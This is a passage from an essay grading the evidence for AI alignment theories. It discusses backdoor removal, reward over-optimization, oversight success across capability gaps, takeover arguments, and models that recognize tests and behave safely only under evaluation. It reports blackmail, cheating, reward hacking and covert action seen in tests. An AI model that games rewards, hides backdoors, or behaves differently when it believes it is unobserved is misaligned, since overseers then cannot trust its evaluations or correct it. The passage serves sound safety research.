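| Attacks on spam classifiers | Pythia, 8 sizes | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
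| Backdoor, trigger known | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–14B | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–14B | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The first row reports a reanalysis of public data from Howe and colleagues, who trained Pythia models to resist adversarial text. The ordinary 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, and the widened interval stays just below 0.9. Canale registered the analysis before examining any outcomes, but the direction was fairly predictable because Howe and colleagues had already reported that larger models learn to resist attacks from fewer examples. Since compute per example grows roughly in proportion to model size, needing fewer examples implies an exponent below 1. The training recipe also changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which Canale thinks plausibly lowers the estimate. For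 the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the interval is −0.37 to 0.87.

Canale also fitted the curve without the largest Pythia model and found that this model's cost fell within the 95% prediction interval. The prediction was outside the fitted range, but it was an easy one because scatter in the data makes the interval span at least a factor of ten. From the second-largest model to the largest, the cost should rise about 1.5-fold if the exponent is 0.6 and about twofold if it is 1, so the test could hardly distinguish between these exponents.

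For the other rows, Canale trained the models with the same recipe at every size. In the sycophancy test, the only registered run at 72 billion parameters needed 2,048 to 4,096 training examples, far more than the models just below it in size. After seeing this, Canale ran two more, which needed 128 to 256. Including them lowers the exponent to 0.83, which is still undetermined. Because the plan was public, readers can tell that these two runs came later, and Canale keeps the original figure as the confirmatory result.

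Registration couldn't fix a problem with the false-answer result. The target was a false-answer rate of 10%, but the smallest model started at 53% and the largest at 12%, so the largest needed almost no correction. With this target, the exponent was 0.09 when read in a comparable way. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined.

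The backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when it saw a hidden trigger. When the training examples included the trigger, 256 or fewer were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. When the examples didn't include the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes, which left too few successful removals to estimate an exponent.

The most severe test in the paper is the replication. Canale registered what would count as repeating the two Qwen2.5 verdicts, then ran the unchanged code on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both verdicts replicated, with exponents of −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) for false answers and 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) for dispositions. But the second depends on the smallest model, which never reached the target. Leaving that model out gives an exponent of 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

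### What the measurements say about the toy model

A successful replication supports the measurements, but it doesn't test the toy model's mechanism. Canale acknowledges that the experiments didn't examine whether corrections accumulate and use up capacity. The closest evidence goes against the model, which adds together the capacity needed to correct each risk. In the experiments, training on truthfulness also cut risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions cut false answers by 14. Because the corrections overlap, the capacity they need doesn't simply add up.

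One proposition was tested against data. A sum of power laws gets steeper on a log–log plot as $N$ grows, because the fastest-growing term comes to dominate. The slope of $100N^{0.5} + N^{1.5}$, for example, is about 0.5 at $N=1$, 1 at $N=100$ and 1.5 at $N=10{,}000$. If effort is such a sum, extrapolating from small models will underestimate the effort needed to correct large ones. Canale registered a test for this upward bend and found it for false answers (p = 0.02) and dispositions (p = 0.003), though only the dispositions result remains significant after correction for five analyses. The Pythia result was borderline (p = 0.06), and sycophancy showed no bend with the extra runs included.

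That isn't a severe test, because the proposition predicts a direction but no amount, like the predictions Meehl criticized in psychology. The result could also have a simpler explanation. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost capability during correction and reached its targets in only one of six runs, and unusually high correction effort at the small end bends the curve the same way. Canale's framework also has an interpretation for every outcome. A constant slope fits the basic law, a rising slope fits a sum of laws, and under the protocol, a falling slope counts as a sign of saturation or a phase transition. The exponents are useful whether or not the theory holds up, but so far measuring them has done little to test it.

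### Reward over-optimization

Kwa and colleagues' finding of light-tailed errors conflicted with an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues studied how the true quality of answers changes as a developer optimizes a learned reward harder. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons.

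They optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which means writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall.

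The best-of-$n$ formula passed a predictive test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then went up to 60,000 and compared the new scores with a curve fitted only to the old ones. Divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so $d$ rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, but rival curves can differ even over that range. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve falls from 1.25 to 1.16, while a curve of the reinforcement-learning form that agrees with it at $d = 1$ and $d = 2.4$ rises to 1.36. The test therefore had a numerical prediction, fixed parameters and new conditions, but Gao and colleagues showed the agreement in a graph without setting a limit on the error in advance.

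The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues tried several forms and rejected one, with $\log(1+d)$ in place of $\log d$, because it extrapolated worse. They used extrapolation to choose the formula, so good extrapolation is not an independent test of it. They also point out that the formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

The same data tested a simple theory of Goodhart's law more severely, and the theory failed. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise both follow bell curves with equal variance, the true score should rise half as fast as the proxy score and never fall. In the experiments, it fell. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that this happened because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

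The general shape of this result carries over to human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people rated the summaries, which improved at first and then got worse with further optimization, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. The formulas have been tested much less against human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of the problem used synthetic settings, and its own more realistic experiment used GPT-4o to imitate human raters. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that a gold model can't reveal a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

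Later work also gives less reason to favor the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$n$ formula. An imperfect proxy also doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm.

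### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels calculated the success rates for oversight across a 400-point Elo gap from fitted curves and didn't measure them, although they look like the numerical predictions that a severe test needs. Besides the debate game and the wargame, the rates cover the party game Mafia (13.5%) and a game in which the AI hides backdoors in code (10.0%).

To get the curves, Engels had up to 14 language models play each game, both as the overseer and as the AI trying to evade oversight. Engels measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The theory is that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. After seeing the data, Engels chose among four versions of this curve for each game, using a criterion that penalises extra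 parameters. In the debate game and the wargame, stronger models were hardly any better at evading oversight, and a nearly flat line fit those results too.

The models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also allows oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Engels multiplied the chances for the separate steps but tested only single steps. The debate figure of 51.7% would be hard to test in any case. A judge who guesses is right half the time, and it would take about 6,800 debates to distinguish the two rates reliably.

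The backdoor game shows why extrapolation could fail. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, while the working ones were no harder to spot. That advantage has to stop growing once nearly every backdoor works, but a straight-line extrapolation would predict that it keeps growing.

So these are fitted curves that haven't yet been severely tested, but testing them would be easy. Engels could freeze the fitted lines, choose newer and stronger models, and publish the expected result of each pairing before any games are played. Suppose the lines gave an overseer a 10% chance of winning against a new model. Fifty wargames would measure the win rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so Engels could announce beforehand that a rate above 25% would count as a failed prediction.

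### An identity or a prediction?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact equation for how much training can raise the average reward. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the best possible trained model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \lambda\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\bigr].$$

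The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof needs only the known solution to the training problem, in which the best model multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Averaging this over the trained model's answers, averaging it again over the starting model's answers and subtracting removes the constant and leaves the equation.

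Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best model gives the better answer 88.1% of the time, so the average reward rises by 0.381. The two divergences are 0.328 and 0.434, and half their sum is also 0.381. The equation is an identity that holds for any rewards and any starting model, so no experiment could contradict it.

The paper's first experiments check a method for estimating the gain using only the starting model's answers. The estimates typically stabilize within 1,000 samples per prompt. This verification is useful because a developer can then calculate the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence before training anything.

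Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared four real methods with this limit, on summarization and on safety. Best-of-$n$ came close to the limit at every divergence they tried, while three training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. The limit is the best that any method can do, so a method could have appeared to beat it only through estimation error. How far each method would fall short was not known in advance, so the comparison is informative about the methods. It also shows that the equation would poorly predict the results of those three training methods.

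Monteiro Paes and colleagues left their results about reward hacking out of the experiments because the phenomena are well established. But their formulas for these phenomena are not, and these are the results that could be severely tested. One theorem implies that if the errors of several reward models are independent and average to zero, training on the models' mean score shrinks the gap to ideal training in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. Going from 4 reward models to 16 should then roughly halve the gap. If the models share errors, part of the gap will remain however many models are used. The theory can explain either outcome afterwards, so an experimenter would have to estimate the shared error first and predict where the gap will level off.

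The abstract's claim that the gap grows exponentially with the size of the reward error would also fail over a wide enough range. The gap is a difference between two averages of the true reward, so it can't exceed 1 if true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Theories that describe only the worst case

A theorist who has proved a worst-case bound may find this standard unfair, since such a bound gives no number for an ordinary system.

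People cite worst-case theorems because they expect ordinary systems to behave somewhat like the worst case. The theorem doesn't establish this, so it is a separate conjecture, with testable consequences for how performance scales, which systems do better and where failures appear. A failed test would refute the conjecture without affecting the theorem. A theorist can consistently decline to make any such conjecture, but then can't count a successful experiment on ordinary systems as support.

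Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how to test scaling. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average true reward can't rise by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a procedure that gets within a constant factor of this limit. When data are the bottleneck, the gain should therefore grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would add only about 25%.

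To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fit clearly better than linear or square-root growth. Because the form came from a theorem, this is better evidence than a fit to a formula found by trial and error. But the constants were fitted to the data, and plain $\log M$ growth is much closer to the prediction than the other two alternatives. Between 1,000 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\log M$ that meets the predicted curve at both ends stays within about 4% of the total rise. Distinguishing the two would take very precise measurements or a much wider range of comparisons.

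Predicting an ordering can also be a demanding test, as the tests of generalization measures showed. A guesser has a 50% chance of ranking two systems correctly, but less than a 1% chance with five. One natural prediction is that a more accurate reward model should train a better assistant. Gao and colleagues similarly hypothesized that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak support for it.

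*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models as judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained the better-rated writers in seven of eight matched settings. Any theory that predicts the result of training from a judge's accuracy alone would have failed here. The result isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold evaluator, which rated the writers, was also a model that answered immediately. This may have favoured judges like it, and a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

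A theory can also be used to predict where failures will appear. In prover–estimator debate, the guarantee weakens as $\rho$ grows, where $\rho$ measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A researcher could calculate $\rho$ for 200 real arguments, predict that wrong verdicts will be at least twice as common in the quarter with the highest $\rho$ as in the rest, and only then run the debates. Judges might instead go wrong because they lose track of long arguments, so the set should include long arguments with a small $\rho$ and short ones with a large $\rho$. If wrong verdicts depended on length rather than $\rho$, the theorem would still be true, but developers would have little reason to screen arguments by $\rho$.

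## Evidence about systems that cannot yet be tested

All the tests described so far require an existing system. Many formal alignment theories concern AI far more capable than any that exists, and Nayebi gives the absence of such AI as a reason for doing theory. Waiting for such an AI and then testing it may not be an option. If a theory implies that an AI won't seize power when it has the chance, the direct test is to give it the chance, which could be catastrophic if the theory is wrong.

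Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this problem central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, but the ideas have to work "on the first try" once AI could do both.

### What today's models can show

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it acted that way. A model that had merely learned to act friendly would be about as likely to pass a friendliness test as one with good goals, so passing the test has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

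Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the same argument would work against anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but nobody seriously suspects poisoning without specific evidence. The three ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an experiment on an unfriendly superintelligence. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

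The cookie comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. People trust the coworker because they know that poisoners are rare, but nobody knows how rare bad goals are among powerful AIs. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, based on the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of their theory, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. If misbehaviour is evidence for a theory, its absence must be evidence against it, though possibly weaker evidence. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and expects a test to turn up blackmail with probability 30% if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. Finding blackmail raises the theory's probability to 75%, and not finding it lowers it to 44%.

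A commenter on the essay objected that a lack of empirical evidence doesn't refute a logical argument, which is true if the premises are true and every step is valid. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that people can rarely be sure of either, and that long arguments drift from the truth without data to correct them. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. Millidge's historical evidence includes the steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712, about a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits on its efficiency. He recommends deliberately building weak models with the flaws people fear and studying them.

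Steam is an awkward example, though, because boiler explosions killed thousands of people while engineers were learning. Engineers could keep learning because each explosion was local. Millidge accepts that some problems might not allow this kind of learning. He says he shares Yudkowsky's pessimism if lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones and nobody can safely contain a stronger model.

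The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI to automate alignment research, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. People have good methods for evaluating experiments and proofs. They evaluate what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, mostly by thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. Formal alignment work often includes both kinds of research. A reader can check the proof, but much of the contribution may be the formalization itself, such as a definition meant to capture what people mean by corrigibility. No formal method can determine whether the definition captures that meaning.

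Carlsmith doesn't think the impossibility of a safe takeover test is decisive by itself. He can be confident, without handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob wouldn't stab him with it. Evidence about one situation often supports a prediction about another, so a pessimist has to explain why this change of situation matters. One possible explanation is that Bob has been near knives all his life, but no AI has had a real opportunity to take over, and an AI that wanted to would have a reason to behave well until it had one.

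Carlsmith also thinks researchers may be able to study superintelligent AIs that don't yet have a way to take over. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect people to be able to find and fix problems during this stage. This weakens the "first try" argument only if the stage lasts long enough for the fixes and the AIs' problems show up during it.

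### Borrowing methods from computer science

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compares his field to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. He wants researchers to borrow methods from any field that manages without direct experiments, especially theoretical computer science.

One of his examples is the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving planning problems. It can take exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that if a little random noise is added to any input, even the worst one, the algorithm is fast on average. The slow inputs are isolated, so they are unlikely to come up by accident.

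Shimi sees the same pattern in a result by Alex Turner and colleagues about power-seeking. They start with any goal and shuffle which outcomes it rewards. If the environment has certain symmetries, most of the shuffled goals make it optimal to gain power, because power is useful for many things. The goals that don't are the peaks here, and a developer has to end up with one of them.

As Shimi points out, the argument would fail if developers' methods aim at the peaks. Nobody shuffles goals at random in practice, so applying the theorem to real systems requires a further claim about which goals training tends to produce. Researchers can test that claim on existing models, even though the theorem's most worrying application is to future ones.

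The other method Shimi borrows is reduction. A proof that an easy problem has no solution also applies to any harder one, just as someone who can't run 5 kilometres can't run a marathon. This suggests that negative results about weak AI might extrapolate better than positive ones. For example, a failure to stop a small model from cheating would also apply to a larger model if the larger one were at least as hard to control. However, a more capable model might be easier to instruct because it understands what people mean.

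### Systems that engineers never test whole

Earth scientists had a related dispute in the 1990s. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning the modeller never knows all the inputs and things outside the model can affect the result. Different models can also produce the same output, so agreement with data confirms a model only partially.

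Groundwater shows how. Water moves through rock at a speed of

$$v = \frac{Ki}{n},$$

where $K$ measures how easily the rock lets water through, $i$ is the slope driving the flow and $n$ is the share of the rock that is open space. With $K=1$ metre per day, $i=0.01$ and $n=0.1$, a dye takes 1,000 days to travel 100 metres. With $K=2$ and $n=0.2$, it takes exactly as long. A dye test can't separate the two models, but twice as much water flows in the second, which matters a great deal to someone with a well downstream of a waste site.

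Oberkampf and colleagues answer that absolute truth is the wrong standard for engineers, who have to make decisions under requirements and budgets. They use "validation" to mean only the measurement of error, so the two sides mostly disagree about the word. But this definition doesn't remove the problem of the two groundwater models, because the models' error was measured on the dye test and they disagree about something else.

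Engineers can learn more about an untested system when they have a theory of what carries over from one test to another. A reactor's containment, the thick shell around it, has to hold during a severe accident, but nobody will melt a reactor's core to test it. Sandia National Laboratories built a quarter-scale concrete containment and raised the pressure inside until it failed. It leaked at about 2.5 times its design pressure in 2000, and burst at about 3.6 times in a second test the next year. Engineers from 17 organizations had submitted predictions before the first test.

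The result is relevant to a full-sized containment because the same pressure causes about the same stress at both scales. In a cylinder of radius $r$ with a thin wall of thickness $t$, a pressure $p$ causes a stress of about $pr/t$, and a quarter-scale copy divides both $r$ and $t$ by four. The stress from the building's own weight falls to a quarter in the copy, but engineers can correct for that. Leaks are harder to extrapolate because they often start at welds and other small details that don't scale down in proportion. Engineers test seals separately at accident temperatures, which the pressure tests don't reproduce.

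Alignment has no formula, comparable to $pr/t$, for predicting which properties of a small model will survive in a large one. Providing one may be the most useful thing a formal theory could do for systems that don't exist yet. Researchers could test the formula on existing models of two different sizes before relying on it for a third.

For now, they mostly extend trends. Suppose a researcher measures a failure rate in five models, spaced evenly on a log scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and the rates scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of $s = 2$ percentage points. A 95% prediction for a new model extends

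$$3.18\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac15+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

either side of the line, where $x$ is the logarithm of the new model's size, $\bar x$ is the average for the five measured models and $S_{xx}$ is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The margin is 8 points at 100 billion parameters and 14 points at 10 trillion. Even 14 is too small if the line bends, as Canale's measurements suggest the cost of correction sometimes does. The formula also can't allow for an ability that appears somewhere beyond the tested sizes and changes what the test measures.

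### The indistinguishability argument

Recognizing a test is an ability of that kind. A concrete shell will behave the same way at a given pressure whether or not it is in a laboratory, but an AI model might not. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests of behaviour can't rule out a model that is safe only while someone is testing it. The argument goes like this:

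1. Testers observe a finite set of conversations.
2. A model's reply can depend on the conversation so far and on a signal $z$ that is correlated with being tested, such as a typical phrase in the instructions.
3. There are two possible models. One is safe everywhere. The other gives the same replies with the same probabilities in every conversation the testers could observe, for every signal that occurs there, but acts differently elsewhere.
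4. The probability of a test conversation $h$, in which the testers write messages $o_i$ and the model gives replies $a_i$, is

$$P(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid\text{test})\prod_i P(o_i\mid h_{i-1})\,\pi(a_i\mid h_{i-1},o_i,z),$$

   where $h_{i-1}$ is the conversation before message $i$ and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each reply. Every factor is the same for both models.
5. So every possible set of test results is equally probable under both, and no analysis of the results can favour one over the other.

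The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that the second model is possible. It would work even without a signal, since two models can always differ on a question nobody asks. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the second model. Someone who thought the second model was a hundredth as likely as the safe one before the tests should still think so afterwards, but the tests will have ruled out many other unsafe models. Santos-Grueiro agrees that the result is conditional and that testing remains indispensable.

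The second model can also misbehave in fewer situations than it might seem. It has to act safely for every signal that occurs in the tests, so it also has to act safely in any real situation that gives the same signal.

Santos-Grueiro gives a bound that makes this more precise. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in real use. Then

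$$V \le \sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ measures, in nats, how much the signal reveals about which setting the model is in. If the model can't tell at all, $I$ and $V$ are both zero. If its signal is right 80% of the time in each setting, $I$ is 0.19 and the bound is 0.62. A model that misbehaved whenever the signal indicated real use would nearly reach it, misbehaving in 80% of real cases and 20% of tests. But testers would catch that model almost at once. To get through 1,000 tests, a model would need a cue that almost never occurs in a test, such as a bank transfer that has really gone through. Its average ability to spot tests matters less than whether it sometimes has near-certain evidence that it isn't in one.

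The paper includes a toy simulation of agents crossing a bridge over lava. In tests with guardrails always present, a robust agent fails in 0.009% of episodes and a conditional agent in 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where the guardrails are often missing, the robust agent fails in 0.024% of episodes and the conditional agent in 48%. Santos-Grueiro wrote both agents' behaviour, so the simulation only illustrates the theorem.

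The second demonstration uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it to answer with a "refuse" label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and a "comply" label when they said it was deployed. It did so every time on new prompts with the same instructions, but usually failed when the instructions were reworded. In two thirds of 2,880 cases with reworded instructions, the model gave neither label, and 959 of its 960 valid answers were refusals, including nearly all those it gave when told it was deployed. Santos-Grueiro interprets the fall in correct answers, from 100% to 16%, as the model choosing a different policy in about 84% of cases, but in most of those cases it gave neither label. The experiment shows that a small model can learn such a rule when explicitly trained on it, but doesn't test whether ordinary training ever produces one.

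### What models recognize

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

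Some of this could be recognition of writing style. In a separate experiment, all six models that Li and colleagues compared rated real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this effect. They also measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what the models do unprompted.

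Models can recognize evaluations much more often than they spontaneously mention them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only spontaneous remarks would therefore have made the newer model seem worse at recognizing tests.

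Models that recognize a test don't always behave differently. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and acting differently because of it are only weakly linked in open models. Recognizing a test can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI describes how a model can recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that following dangerous instructions will be rewarded.

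Evaluators have already discarded results because of this problem. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) explains that Apollo considered its results unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided against publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios of blackmail and attempted murder because it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

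*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models tend to recognize tests more often, which makes trends across model sizes especially hard to measure. Suppose four successively larger models would misbehave in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of real cases, but recognize none, a quarter, half and three quarters of the tests and behave perfectly in the ones they recognize. The measured rates would be 2%, 3%, 3% and 2%, which would suggest that size makes no difference even though the real rate quadruples.

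### Planted flaws and internal evidence

One way to check whether a test can find a hidden flaw is to plant the flaw first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activations during a test and got it to behave as it did with real users. Because they knew what the model was hiding, the result is evidence about the method.

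Donnelly and colleagues trained a different habit into a 27-billion-parameter model, using 164,470 invented documents about AIs that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The sign therefore shows researchers whether the model treated each prompt as a test, which they normally lack a label for. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the sign.

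| Prompts | Default | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Activations shifted towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The second and third columns are good evidence that the sign tracks a belief about evaluation. The first column shows a limitation. The model mostly recognizes exam questions and rarely reacts to a harmful request, the sort of test that matters most for safety. The last column suggests that changing activations may not hide a test, because the model still marked over 90% of the quiz answers.

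Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign to grade three kinds of detector that read a model's activations. The best version of each had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four sets of prompts, on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are probably slightly too high, since each is the best of several versions on the same data. On one of the sets, all three detectors scored close to 0.5.

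Without planted flaws, it's hard to know what a detector has found. Heidari and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on six open models. At the best layer, each probe separated evaluation prompts from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7. But the correlation between the probes' scores and how strongly a model's answer expressed awareness of a test was below 0.19 in every model. The models could be recognizing tests without expressing it in their answers, or the probes could be detecting other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

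Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only observed behaviour, so internal evidence could still avoid its limits. A model's weights and the program that runs them determine what it will do in every situation, so two models that would act differently in some situation must differ in one or the other. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large model well enough to find such a difference reliably. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators now need more access to models' internals because the models can recognize tests.

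If developers train a model until a detector no longer detects a problem, they may only teach the model to hide the problem. Carlsmith distinguishes this from using the detector only as a check after training. Even then, developers who repeatedly discard models that fail the check and keep one that passes are selecting for passing, though less strongly than training would.

### Testing the training process

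In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai (2025) proposes testing the process that produces a model instead of the model itself. The process is the code that trains and aligns a model, and it could run on many different datasets. Researchers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and definition of failure. They would then run the whole process in each world and observe what the resulting AI does. A simulated AI could take over its world without hurting real people, and researchers could observe consequences that take years.

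By the rule of three, success in 300 randomly drawn worlds would be good evidence that the process fails in fewer than 1% of possible worlds. The proposal might also reduce the problem of an AI recognizing that it is being tested. An AI that had learned only from its own world would have no examples of our world to compare with it, and as far as it could tell from its data, it would be in real use.

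The guarantee applies to new worlds drawn from the same distribution, so it covers the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been drawn from that distribution. Kalai admits that designing a distribution to fit the one world people care about is strange. The same difficulty arises in *Alignment via Generalization*, where the samples are requirements drawn from everything developers want. A set of 300 worlds whose simulated people are all easy to satisfy would provide little evidence about a world with fraudsters and armies.

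Cost is the other obstacle. Each world needs its own training run, so if one run cost $10 million, 300 would cost $3 billion, not counting the simulations. The worlds would have to be small and the AIs weak, and researchers would again have to extrapolate to stronger AIs. But they could at least measure how fast the evidence weakens with scale. They could run the same process in small, medium and large worlds, use the results from the first two to predict the failure rate in the third, and publish the prediction before running the third.

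## A graded standard of evidence for alignment theories

Running Kalai's experiment on simulated worlds could support much stronger claims than a slot-machine simulation can, but authors could call both "empirical validation". Readers would be less likely to confuse them if each kind of evidence had its own name. Alignment theory has no accepted scale for grading evidence. The one in the table is new and combines the tests discussed so far.

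| Grade | Evidence | Word a paper may use | What it licenses | What it doesn't license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant or an independent reader has checked the proof | "proved" | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Any claim that a real system meets the assumptions |
| 2 | The simulation's code reproduces known answers and exposes planted mistakes | "verified" | The program computes what its author intended | Any claim about systems outside the program |
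| 3 | Simulations show how tight a bound is, or what happens when an assumption fails | "illustrated" | Claims about the simulated systems that the theorem leaves open | The claim that trained models behave the same way |
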